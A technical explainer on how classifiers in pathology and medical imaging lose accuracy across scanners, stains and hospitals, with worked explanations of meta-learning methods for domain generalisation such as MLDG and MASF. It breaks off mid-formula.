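Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, measured accuracy on 14 diagnoses of soft-tissue tumours and their lookalikes. They took eight cases of each, all stained at the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in England, and scanned every slide on Aperio, Hamamatsu and 3DHistech machines. For each of seven models, they trained three classifiers, one per scanner, and tested them all on 280 Aperio scans. With CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet50, accuracy fell noticeably when the training scans came from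 a different machine. TITAN and UNI-v2 were about equally accurate whichever scanner was used for training.

Chai and colleagues drew some of the training cases from the same cohort as the test slides, and they do not mention excluding overlaps when describing their method. Any overlap would exaggerate the scanner effect, because the classifier trained on Aperio scans would have seen some of the exact test images during training.

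### Slides stained in different laboratories

The same team also varied the laboratory while holding the scanner constant. They trained classifiers on 835 slides stained at RNOH and tested them on 280 other RNOH slides and on 813 slides from a collection stained at 74 institutions. All the scans came from Aperio machines. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses, so each diagnosis counts equally.

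| Model | RNOH slides (%) | Multi-institution slides (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 92.1 | 85.9 | 6.2 |
| TITAN | 93.2 | 86.9 | 6.3 |
| PRISM | 88.2 | 81.1 | 7.1 |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9 | 84.2 | 9.7 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1 | 73.7 | 17.4 |
| Google Path Foundation | 91.1 | 73.6 | 17.5 |
| ResNet50 | 82.1 | 46.6 | 35.5 |

ResNet50, a conventional network with no pretraining on other pathology images, lost more than 33 percentage points of accuracy on the 14-way classification task. The foundation models lost 6 to 18 points. UNI-v2 and CONCH-v1.5 were only 2.8 points apart on the familiar slides but 10.5 points apart on the unfamiliar ones, so a test at the training hospital would have revealed little of this difference.

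Accuracy also varied widely between diagnoses, which the averages don't show. It held up for synovial sarcoma and desmoid fibromatosis, but was lowest for nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma. One might expect a uniform change of colour to affect the diagnoses more evenly, although some may depend on colour more than others.

The two test sets differed in more than stain. The second set came from the archives of RNOH, a specialist hospital, and consisted mostly of slides prepared elsewhere. Many were presumably referrals for a second opinion, which may be harder to diagnose. When the researchers added 121 slides from the same collection to the training set, accuracy on the remaining 813 rose significantly for four of the seven models. Case difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss for at least those four.

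To isolate the effect of staining, Chai and colleagues cut thin consecutive sections from one tumour of each type and sent them to 30 hospital laboratories, which stained them using their usual procedures. They then scanned each section on all three scanners. Measurements of stain colour grouped mainly by scanner, and so did UNI-v2's features within each diagnosis. TITAN's features showed little grouping by scanner, and neither model's features grouped visibly by laboratory.

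Chai and colleagues conclude that the scanner is a dominant source of lost performance, but the drops in the table occurred with the scanner held constant. If the stain affects the features as little as the maps suggest, other differences between the slides, such as tissue fixation or the choice of cases, must account for much of the loss. However, the maps are weak evidence, as Carloni and colleagues' result for UNI illustrates.

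### Camelyon17 and the unseen hospital

The best-known test of how classifiers handle a change of hospital uses lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues collected slides from five Dutch medical centres for two public competitions, Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, and described them in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (2018). They outlined the tumours in 50 of the Camelyon17 slides, ten from each centre. They consulted a neighbouring section with a stain that marks tumour cells when the ordinary stain left doubt.

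The *WILDS* benchmark divides these 50 slides into about 450,000 patches, each 96 pixels wide, or a little over 90 µm of tissue. The classifier must decide whether the central 32-pixel square of a patch contains any tumour. Half of the patches in each part of the dataset are positive, so guessing would score 50%. The training patches come from three hospitals. Patches from a fourth are used to choose settings, and patches from the fifth are used for the final test.

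*WILDS* trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, from scratch with standard training and repeated the run ten times. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the same kind of network as a starting point for statistical work. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Experiment | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital | Drop at fifth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
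| *WILDS*, mean of ten runs | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, one network | 96.6 | 78.7 | 67.3 | 29.3 |

Accuracy at the fourth hospital dropped by 8.3 points in *WILDS* and 17.9 in the 2026 experiment. Model selection is a likely reason for the difference. *WILDS* stopped training when accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest, which inflates the result there, while the 2026 experiment chose its network using only the three training hospitals.

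The fifth hospital is not typical, because *WILDS* chose it for having the most visually distinctive patches. Accuracy there also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the ten runs, which differed only in their random starting points. Two developers could use the same training procedure, see similar accuracy at the training hospitals and still get classifiers whose accuracy differs by ten points or more at a new hospital.

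The accuracy at the training hospitals is probably too high for a fair comparison. Those test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and adjacent patches share two thirds of their area, so a network can score well partly because it trained on nearly the same tissue. This is a more extreme version of the patient overlap in some BreaKHis experiments. Some of the 22.9-point drop would probably also appear with new patients at the training hospitals.

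A second *WILDS* experiment avoids this problem by making the same kind of comparison as for the wheat heads. The team moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the network's unfamiliarity with that hospital accounts for at least about 12 points of the drop, and possibly more, because one slide shows only a little of what is distinctive there. The remaining gap of about 10 points to the training hospitals could come from further unfamiliarity, harder tissue or the overlapping patches.

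### Hospital signatures in foundation models

The features of a foundation model often reveal which hospital a slide came from, although nobody trained the model to recognise hospitals. To measure this, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. Their robustness index is the ratio of the two totals:

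R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here i runs over all patches and j over the 50 nearest neighbours of patch i. y is the cancer type, c is the centre, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the average patch has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 30/40 = 0.75.

Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's features with 99.3% accuracy, whereas always guessing the most common centre would be right 25% of the time. The classifier's accuracy for cancer type was only 83.0%.

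The index does not measure how useful the features are. In this dataset the five cancer types happen to have the same set of frequencies as the five centres, so a model with random features would score about 1, which is higher than or close to the scores of nine of the ten real models. The index therefore needs to be read together with the accuracy for cancer type, as de Jong and colleagues recommend.

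They also traced how the hospital signature leads to errors by examining the neighbours that supplied each wrong label in a nearest-neighbour classifier. If the hospital had no influence, one fifth of these neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the same hospital.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) developed this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB, and tested 20 foundation models on it. Its four datasets come from three public sources: the American tumour archive TCGA, Camelyon and a collection of oesophageal cancer slides. Together they contain around 100,000 patches in 28 biological classes from 34 centres, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work.

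PathoROB has three measures. The first, a robustness index, is again based on the nearest neighbours of each patch. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes it as measuring how far biological features dominate over features of the medical centre. The second, a clustering score, measures whether the feature space as a whole is organised by biology or by centre. The third is the drop in performance when the features are used for a diagnostic task.

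None of the 20 models was fully robust. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the index in the preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher (ρ = 0.692). These scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones because the earlier index has no upper limit and the datasets differ. The researchers could identify the hospital of origin from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. On Camelyon slides from two centres, Phikon-v2's features separated first by centre, while Virchow2's separated first into tumour and normal tissue and then by centre.

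Features that reveal the hospital do not necessarily cause errors, just as Bayramoglu and colleagues' network could recognise the magnification and still classify the tumours. They become a risk when the hospital predicts the diagnosis in the training data. If most tumour patches come from hospital A and most normal patches from hospital B, a classifier may use the hospital as a shortcut and call a tumour from hospital B normal. One part of PathoROB consists of 94 combinations of two classes and two centres that researchers can use to set up this situation.

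BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue in training. Kömen and colleagues examined predictions for single patches and whole slides, searches for similar cases, and automatic grouping of images. They found that models with a lower robustness index generalised less well and were more prone to potentially dangerous failures. The size of the loss depends on how strongly hospital and diagnosis coincide in the training data, so results from a deliberately unbalanced training set show what can happen but do not estimate the usual loss in a clinic.

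Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, a company that uses PathoROB to show that its own model, Atlas 2, is robust. The benchmark, datasets and code are public, so others can check the rankings.

### Why a hospital difference is not an imaging difference

If every slide from one hospital comes from scanner 1 and every slide from another comes from scanner 2, no analysis of those slides alone can separate the scanner's effect from the hospital's. Camelyon17 reduces this problem only slightly. Litjens and colleagues scanned the slides of three centres on one 3DHistech machine, but Utrecht used a Hamamatsu scanner and the laboratory LabPON used a Philips one. Leaving out Utrecht or LabPON therefore changes the stain, the patients and the scanner together.

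The disease also differs between centres. Of the 100 Camelyon17 training slides from each centre, 22 from Rijnstate Hospital and four from LabPON had a micrometastasis, at most 2 mm across, as their largest tumour deposit. Labelling is a smaller concern in this dataset because one group of observers outlined the tumours from all five centres. Where each hospital labels its own images, differences between pathologists could also cause a drop in performance.

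Researchers commonly train a chest X-ray classifier on the CheXpert collection and test it on Chest-Xray14, which has 112,120 images from other hospitals. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) points out that the two collections differ markedly in disease prevalence, patient position and image contrast. Here too, a fall in accuracy could come from any of these differences.

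Some studies do not show whether accuracy fell. In *Domain Generalization for Mammogram Classification by Suppressing Domain-Specific Features*, Chen, Sun and colleagues used three collections of mammograms from different machines, leaving each out of training in turn. With standard training, accuracy on the unseen collection was 72.9%, 74.5% and 75.6%. Without a test on the machines used in training, readers cannot tell whether the errors come from the change of equipment or the difficulty of the task.

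The size of the measured loss can also depend on the metric, as it does for wildlife cameras. One *WILDS* dataset contains photographs from cameras triggered by passing animals. After training on 243 cameras, a network identified the species correctly in 75.7% of new photographs from the same cameras and 71.6% from 48 unseen ones, a drop of only 4.1 points. But its macro F1 score fell from 47.0 to 31.0. For each species, this score combines the share of its photographs that the network finds with the share of the network's identifications of that species that are correct, then gives all species equal weight. The network's performance thus fell far more on rare species than on common ones. *WILDS* attributes the drop both to changes in lighting, camera angle and background between cameras and to differences in which animals appear.

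A laboratory can remove the differences between patients by repeating one experiment many times. The company Recursion ran the same experiment on human cells in 51 batches and photographed the cells under a fluorescence microscope. *WILDS* trained a network to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells had received. The network's accuracy was 39.8% when the training set included images from the test batches and 29.9% when it did not. This is a relative drop of a quarter, although the cell types, treatments and procedure were nominally the same.

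Even this loss comes partly from real biological differences between batches of cells, not only from imaging. A slightly richer culture medium makes cells multiply faster, as does a treatment that activates growth genes, so this kind of batch difference resembles the signal that the network is supposed to detect.

### A mammography system in British screening clinics

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied the effect of such a change in a working clinic. They evaluated a Google system that gives each mammogram a cancer score and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score exceeds a threshold. They first applied it to past mammograms, mostly from 2015 and 2016, of 115,973 women from five British screening services.

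Performance was similar across the three manufacturers, but not across two types of machine from one of them. The system would have recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women screened on the older Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of the 4,692 screened on the newer Selenia Dimensions. This is a 73% increase, although Kelly and colleagues call it a doubling in their discussion. The two groups were made up of different women, so some of the difference may come from who attended the clinics with newer machines.

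The second part of the study took place at 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. The system read 9,266 new cases shortly after each screening, but its results did not affect care. The researchers had used older data to set the threshold for each of the two services. After about two weeks, the system was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. If the clinics had followed the system's advice, they would have recalled far more healthy women than intended.

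Yet the system was about as good as before at ranking cancers above normal mammograms, with an AUC of 0.98 in both parts of the study. This can happen if new equipment raises nearly all the scores by a similar amount, because their order stays the same while more of them cross a fixed threshold. Reporting only the AUC would hide this kind of failure. The AUC from the clinics is imprecise, because only 73 of the women had a cancer that screening detected.

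The researchers then used the new data to raise the threshold. Over the following weeks, the system's recall rate at the first service was 6.7%, two points above the human reader's. At the second service it was still 10.0%, more than five points above the human reader's.

Kelly and colleagues name the newer mammography machines as one cause of the change. But the data behind the original threshold were about eight years old, and the human readers had also become more selective since then, particularly at the second service. The mix of cases changed even within the trial, with a higher proportion of cancers after the threshold adjustment than before it. Recall rates also varied considerably from week to week for both the system and the human readers, so it is hard for a clinic to notice quickly that a new machine has changed the results.

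## How meta-learning simulates an unseen domain during training

A developer has no images from the hospital or magnification where the classifier will be used, but can hold back one of the source domains for a single training step and treat it as unseen. Meta-learning methods for domain generalisation do this thousands of times. In each step, called an episode, the training program updates the network using some of the source domains (the meta-train domains) and tests the update on the others (the meta-test domains). MLDG and MASF both work this way, and both adapt MAML, an earlier method with a different purpose.

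### Trial gradient steps in MAML

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, often millions of numbers, written together as Θ. The gradient of a loss L, written L′(Θ), lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient therefore lowers the loss:

Θ ← Θ − αL′(Θ)

The number α is the step size. Standard training repeats this step with one small batch of pooled source images after another.

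Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML for few-shot learning, where a network has to learn a new task from a handful of labelled examples. For each training task, the program takes a trial step on a few examples and measures the loss of the changed weights on other examples of the same task. It then adjusts the original weights so that the loss after a trial step would be lower. Over many tasks i, MAML minimises

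Σᵢ Lᵢ(Θ − αLᵢ′(Θ))

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) produces a good starting point for learning, which may be a poor classifier until it is trained further. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, illustrate this with an example in which each task is to fit a different sine wave. The waves have random heights and positions, so they average to zero, and a network trained on all of them together learns to output a flat line. A network trained with MAML also starts with a nearly flat line, but a few gradient steps on ten points from a new wave bring it close to the right curve.

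Domain generalisation provides no examples from the new domain, so a starting point that needs further training is of no use. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024) therefore stress in their survey, *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, that these methods must generalise instead of adapting. MLDG keeps MAML's trial step but measures the loss after it on images from a different training domain. It also includes the loss before the trial step in the training objective, because the network will be used without one.

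### One episode of MLDG

Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) introduced meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG) in *Learning to Generalize*. If the target domain is the 400× images of BreaKHis and the source domains are 40×, 100× and 200×, one episode runs as follows.

1. The program picks a source domain at random, say 100×, as the meta-test domain. The 40× and 200× images are the meta-train domains.
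2. It computes the meta-train loss F(Θ), which is the average loss on a batch of 40× and 200× images, and its gradient F′(Θ).
3. It takes a trial step to new weights, Θ′ = Θ − αF′(Θ).
4. It computes the meta-test loss G(Θ′), which is the average loss of the trial weights on a batch of 100× images.
5. It returns to the original weights and moves them a small distance in the direction that lowers the combined objective.

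The objective is

F(Θ) + βG(Θ − αF′(Θ))

where β sets how much the meta-test domain counts. The program discards the trial weights and starts the next episode with a new random split. After the last episode, the developer applies Θ directly to the 400× images. The method places no conditions on the design of the network and adds no weights to it.

The meta-test domain is unseen only during the trial step. Its images affect Θ in the same episode through G, and it serves as a meta-train domain in other episodes. The final network has therefore learned from all three source magnifications, as it would in standard training.

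With three source domains and one held back, there are also only three possible splits. Khoee and colleagues list too little variety among episodes among the main difficulties of meta-learning, along with target domains that differ greatly from every source. In the BreaKHis example, holding back 100× tests the network on a magnification between two it has trained on, whereas 400× lies outside the range of the sources. Holding back 200× simulates the shift to 400× better, because going from 100× to 200× doubles the magnification, as does going from 200× to 400×.

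### A reward for gradients that agree

The objective becomes easier to interpret after a first-order Taylor expansion, which estimates a function near a point from its value and slope there. If the weights change by a small amount v, then

G(Θ + v) ≈ G(Θ) + G′(Θ)·v

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. In MLDG the change is the trial step, v = −αF′(Θ), so

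G(Θ − αF′(Θ)) ≈ G(Θ) − α(G′(Θ)·F′(Θ))

Substituting this into the objective gives the form that Li and colleagues derive:

F(Θ) + βG(Θ) − βα(G′(Θ)·F′(Θ))

The terms F and βG are ordinary losses on the source domains. When β is 1 and every source domain is equally likely to be held back, they amount on average to standard training with each domain weighted equally. Only the last term is new. Its minus sign makes the objective lower when the dot product is large and positive, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions. MLDG therefore favours weights at which a step that helps the meta-train domains also helps the meta-test domain.

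Suppose a network has only two weights, which control its reliance on the shape of nuclei and on a colour cast. If α is 0.1 and F′ is (1, 2), the trial step lowers the weights by 0.1 and 0.2. If G′ is (1, −2), the dot product is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, and the trial step raises G by about 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The change in the shape weight lowers G by 0.1, but the change in the colour weight raises it by 0.4. If G′ is (1, 2) instead, the dot product is 5 and the trial step lowers G by about 0.5. Both versions of G′ have the same length, so the difference comes from their direction.

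Standard training also partly handles such a conflict, because it adds the gradients. The sum of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (2, 0), so the colour weight does not change. But opposing gradients rarely cancel exactly, and nothing in standard training moves the weights towards regions where the domains' gradients are similar. Li and colleagues describe their extra term as finding a route to low loss along which the gradients from both sets of domains point in similar directions.

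The dot-product term affects how training proceeds more than which solution it reaches, because the dot product is zero once either gradient is zero, whatever features the network has learned to use. The dot product also grows with the length of the gradients, so the objective rewards steep losses as well as agreement. Li and colleagues tried a variant, MLDG-GC, that divides by the two lengths and so measures only the angle between the gradients. Another variant, MLDG-GN, penalises the length of the meta-test gradient after the trial step, on the reasoning that a good solution for the meta-train domains should leave little to correct on the meta-test domain.

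In their image experiments, Li and colleagues set α to 0.0005 and β to 1, which gives the dot product a weight of 0.0005. The conflict in the example above would then add 0.0015 to the objective instead of 0.3, while a two-class classifier that assigns each class a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. The dot product would have to reach 200 to change the objective by 0.1, for example with two perfectly aligned gradients each about 14 units long. With these settings, MLDG should therefore stay close to standard training unless the gradients are long or change rapidly as the weights move. A small effect could still add up over the 45,000 training steps, and Li and colleagues report lower accuracy on an object-recognition benchmark when α is set to zero.

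### Second derivatives and first-order shortcuts

The last step of an episode is expensive because Θ appears twice in G(Θ − αF′(Θ)). Changing the weights moves the starting point of the trial step, and it also changes F′ and hence the step itself. The chain rule gives the gradient of the meta-test loss with respect to the original weights as

(I − αF″(Θ)) G′(Θ′)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. F″ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how each entry of the gradient F′ changes with each weight.

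The formula is easy to check with a single weight Θ. Let F(Θ) = Θ²/2, so that F′ = Θ and F″ = 1. With α = 0.1, the trial step moves the weight from Θ to 0.9Θ. By the chain rule, the slope of G(0.9Θ) with respect to Θ is 0.9 × G′(0.9Θ), where the factor 0.9 is 1 − αF″. With α = 0.0005, the factor would be 0.9995.

For a network with a million weights, the Hessian would have a trillion entries. Software avoids building it by computing only its product with G′, which takes an additional backward pass through the network, as Finn and colleagues explain. Training with MLDG still takes much longer than standard training. In *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) timed 3,000 training steps of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, at 11.0 minutes with standard training and 49.8 minutes with MLDG.

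The usual shortcut, first-order MLDG, treats F′ as a constant when computing the gradient. This replaces the factor I − αF″ by I, and the update then uses

F′(Θ) + βG′(Θ′)

The trial step still affects the update, because the program measures the gradient of G at the trial weights. Finn and colleagues tested the same shortcut in MAML on a few-shot image benchmark, where it was about as accurate as the full method and sped up the network computation by roughly a third. They suggest the accuracy was similar partly because networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, are locally almost linear, so many second derivatives may be close to zero.

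That explanation must be incomplete for MLDG. If all second derivatives were zero, the meta-test gradient would be the same before and after the trial step, and both first-order and full MLDG would be identical to standard training. Any benefit from rewarding agreement therefore depends on the gradients changing as the weights change.

Nichol and colleagues worked out how much the shortcut loses. Applied to MLDG, and ignoring terms in α² and smaller, their expansion of the meta-test gradient is

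full method: G′ − αG″F′ − αF″G′

first-order shortcut: G′ − αG″F′

The two terms with α in the full method are the two parts of the gradient of −α(F′·G′), the reward for agreement. The shortcut keeps one of them. Nichol and colleagues show that the two parts are equal on average for batches drawn at random from the same task, so the shortcut keeps half of this gradient on average. The two parts are also equal on average in MLDG if each source domain is equally likely to be held back. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) accordingly treats the shortcut in MAML as a biased estimate of the true gradient, which saves computing time and memory.

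An even simpler shortcut uses no explicit meta-test loss. In Reptile, Nichol and colleagues' method, the program takes several ordinary gradient steps on one task, then moves the original weights part of the way towards the result. Each gradient after the first depends on the steps before it, which produces the same agreement term. *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* adapts this by taking one step on each source domain, in random order, before moving the original weights. This version took 11.04 minutes in the timing experiment, about the same as standard training.

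The same paper also describes a slower version that extends MLDG and took 72.6 minutes. It goes through the source domains in random order and evaluates the model on each domain after a trial step on all the earlier ones. Three source domains have six possible orders, compared with three splits in MLDG. The extra term rewards agreement between every pair of domains.

### Evidence on gradient agreement

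In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) explicitly encourage gradients from different source domains to agree by subtracting their average dot product from the ordinary loss. To avoid computing second derivatives, they approximate this objective with an algorithm called Fish, which takes one step per domain and then moves the original weights part of the way towards the resulting weights.

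The simplest demonstration uses inputs with four yes-or-no features. One feature predicts the label equally well in every domain, and each of the other three is useful in only one domain. A model trained the standard way relied heavily on the domain-specific features and was 97% accurate on the two training domains but only 57% on a third. A model whose training rewarded agreement was 93% accurate on all three. The example shows that the idea can work when the reliable feature is present and the unreliable ones differ between the training domains.

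Whether real networks behave this way is less certain. Shi and colleagues report that the dot product between domain gradients, adjusted for their length, rose with Fish and fell during standard training. But *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) finds that the angles between the Fish update and the gradients of individual domains fluctuate considerably, both on coloured digits and on a mix of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In those experiments, the domain gradients were less correlated under Fish than under standard training.

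MLDG does not guarantee that the meta-train and meta-test gradients agree either. *DGS-MLDG* (2026), which applies the method to detecting faked speech, reports that adding the two gradients often leaves them in conflict and slows convergence. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a Taylor expansion of the meta-test loss and recommends intervening directly whenever the gradients' dot product is negative. This is consistent with the small weight given to the agreement term in MLDG's original settings, though speech networks may behave differently from image classifiers.

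*Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* tested a related prediction, that agreement makes features less specific to their domain. The researchers trained a network to recognise which photo collection an image came from, then to recognise objects. Afterwards, an attached classifier was worse at identifying the collection if the object training had used MLDG rather than the standard method. This is indirect evidence, because features can lose information about the domain for other reasons.

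Even perfect agreement between gradients would show only that a feature is useful in all the source domains. Every BreaKHis magnification shows the same patients, so the gradients at 40×, 100× and 200× may well all make the model rely more on a patient's staining, which does not help classify new patients. Testing on separate patients only reveals this failure. To discourage it during training, the meta-train and meta-test batches would also have to contain different patients.

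### The trial step in MASF

Other methods keep the episodes but change what the program learns from them. In *MetaReg*, Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa doubt that an objective designed for fast adaptation suits a problem without target examples, so they use episodes to learn a regulariser. This is a penalty on the weights of the final layers, meant to make a network trained on one source domain work on another. They then fix the penalty and use it to train a new classifier on all the source domains.

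In *Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features*, Dou, Castro and colleagues (2019) raise a different objection to MLDG. Its meta-test loss depends only on the final class probabilities, which they consider too far removed from the features. Their method, MASF, evaluates the trial step by whether the features of different classes relate to one another in the same way in every domain, and whether the features of images in the same class lie close together.

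The network has a feature extractor (weights ψ), a classifier (weights θ) and metric layers (weights ω). The metric layers take the same features as the classifier and turn them into coordinates, so that the distance between two images can measure how different they are. These layers influence the feature extractor during training but are not used to make the final predictions.

An episode again begins with a random split. Dou and colleagues used two meta-train domains and one meta-test domain. The program computes the cross-entropy loss on the meta-train images, which for each image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.22 if p is 0.8 and 1.61 if p is 0.2. The trial step then changes the feature extractor and the classifier:

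(ψ′, θ′) = (ψ, θ) − α∇L_task(ψ, θ)

L_task is the cross-entropy loss, and ∇ is its gradient with respect to ψ and θ. The metric layers do not change at this point.

### Comparing classes across domains

Using the trial weights, the program averages the features of all images in the current batch that share a class and a domain, such as adenosis images at 40×. It passes this average through the classifier to get a score for each class, divides the scores by a temperature τ greater than 1, and converts them into probabilities.

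Dividing the scores by the temperature τ softens the prediction. Scores of 2 and 0 normally become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but with τ = 2 they become 0.73 and 0.27. This gives more weight to the less likely classes, whose probabilities show which classes the network treats as similar. Dou and colleagues give the example of cartoon dogs, which a network more easily mistakes for horses than for houses. They expect such similarities to hold in unseen domains too.

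The program compares the softened predictions for the same class in a meta-train and a meta-test domain. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are identical and grows as they differ:

D(p‖q) = Σᵣ pᵣ log(pᵣ/qᵣ)

Because D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) usually differ, MASF takes their average. Suppose that the average benign image gets probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) for benign and malignant in a meta-train domain and (0.6, 0.4) in the meta-test domain. With natural logarithms,

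D(p‖q) = 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.092

D(q‖p) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

and the average is about 0.098. The program averages this value over all classes and over all pairs of a meta-train and a meta-test domain. The result is the global loss, L_global.

The global loss can be zero even when the predictions are wrong, for example if the average benign image gets probabilities of 0.2 for benign and 0.8 for malignant in both domains. The cross-entropy loss has to prevent this. Comparing predictions across domains also provides less information when there are few classes. With only benign and malignant, the two probabilities add up to 1, so each prediction amounts to a single number and there are no similarities among several classes to preserve.

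Using the eight tumour types gives more relationships to compare, but the averages are less reliable. Dou and colleagues used batches of 128 images per domain. A random batch of that size from BreaKHis would contain only about seven images of adenosis, the rarest type, often from even fewer patients. Differences between domains would then partly reflect which patients happened to be in the batch.

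### The triplet loss and the order of updates

The global loss compares class averages, so it does not ensure that individual images of one class lie close together. For this purpose MASF uses a triplet loss. Each triplet consists of an anchor image a, a positive image p of the same class and a negative image n of a different class. If d is the distance between two images in the coordinates from the metric layers, the loss is

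max(0, d(a, p)² − d(a, n)² + ξ)

The margin ξ sets how much farther away the negative image has to be than the positive one. With a margin of 1 and squared distances of 0.5 to the positive image and 2 to the negative one, the expression is 0.5 − 2 + 1 = −0.5, so the loss is zero. If the squared distance to the negative image is only 1, the loss is 0.5, and training pulls the positive image closer and pushes the negative one away.

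*Magnification Generalization for Histopathology Image Embedding* (Sikaroudi, Ghojogh and colleagues, 2021) applies MASF to the magnifications of BreaKHis. Its loss formula has a plus sign in front of the distance to the negative image. This is presumably a misprint, because the paper describes the loss as separating the classes. Implementing the formula as printed would train the network to pull all images together, whatever their class.

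The triplets come from all source domains, including the meta-test domain. A benign tumour at 40× can be the anchor, with a benign tumour at 200× as the positive and a malignant tumour at 40× as the negative. To reduce the loss, the network must then place the two benign images closer together than the two 40× images. Many triplets already satisfy the margin and others are too difficult to help, so Dou and colleagues select moderately hard ones. They added the metric layers because, in early experiments, applying this kind of loss directly to the features was too restrictive and reduced accuracy on unseen domains.

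For milder shifts, Dou and colleagues suggest a contrastive loss instead, which they used for brain scans from four hospitals. It works on pairs, pulling images of the same class towards a single point and pushing images of different classes apart until they are a fixed distance from each other. They consider this loss too strict when domains look very different.

Once the program has computed both losses at the trial weights, it combines them:

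L_meta = β₁L_global + β₂L_local

L_local is the triplet or contrastive loss. Dou and colleagues set β₁ to 1 and, for the triplet loss, β₂ to 0.005, which brings the terms to a similar scale. The program then returns to the original weights and makes two updates:

(ψ, θ) ← (ψ, θ) − η∇(L_task + L_meta)

ω ← ω − γ∇L_local

The first update changes the feature extractor and the classifier, with step size η, and the second changes the metric layers, with step size γ. As in MLDG, the gradient of L_meta passes through the trial step and involves second derivatives. Dou and colleagues say that this adds little training time, but they were describing an experiment with a small network that received precomputed features.

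MASF uses the meta-test domain differently from MLDG, which minimises the classification loss on that domain's images. In a MASF episode, the meta-test images influence the weights only through the comparison of classes and the triplets, and are left out of the cross-entropy loss. The network learns to classify them in other episodes, when their domain is in the meta-train set.

The trial step in MASF is even smaller than in MLDG. Dou and colleagues set α to 0.00001 and, in one experiment, limited the length of the gradient to 2. With those settings, a step moves the weights by at most 0.00002. If the gradient of L_meta had length 10, the trial step would change L_meta by at most about 0.0002. The losses at the trial weights are therefore almost the same as at the original weights, and MASF behaves much like ordinary training with two additional losses, except that the cross-entropy loss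 leaves out one domain at a time.

MASF could therefore be more accurate than standard training mainly or entirely because of its additional losses, rather than the simulated unseen domain. Separating the two effects requires comparing MASF with a network trained on the same losses without episodes. Dou and colleagues made this comparison on one of their object-recognition benchmarks. Sikaroudi and colleagues, who used the same α for BreaKHis, compared MASF only with standard training.

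## How episodic training pairs mismatched parts of a network

MLDG and MASF imitate an unfamiliar domain by keeping some source images out of a trial step. Another approach keeps no images out and instead connects one part of the network to a partner that was not trained on the current domain. Epi-FCR, the version in *Episodic Training for Domain Generalization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), is named after the three losses it adds, for the feature extractor, the classifier and a random classifier.

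Episodic training builds on the fact that a classifier receives only the features that the extractor computes from an image. When the magnification changes, those features have unfamiliar averages and ranges, much as they would if the extractor were badly tuned. A developer who has no images from the new domain can therefore imitate the change by pairing the classifier with deliberately badly tuned extractors.

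### A separate pair of parts for each domain

In Epi-FCR, a shared extractor φ and classifier w train on images from every source domain. Each source domain i also has its own pair, φᵢ and wᵢ, which trains only on that domain's images. Three source magnifications therefore require four extractors and four classifiers. After training, the developer keeps only the shared pair, so the final network is as small and fast as one from standard training.

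Two ordinary losses train these parts:

L_agg = average of ℓ(w(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over all source domains i

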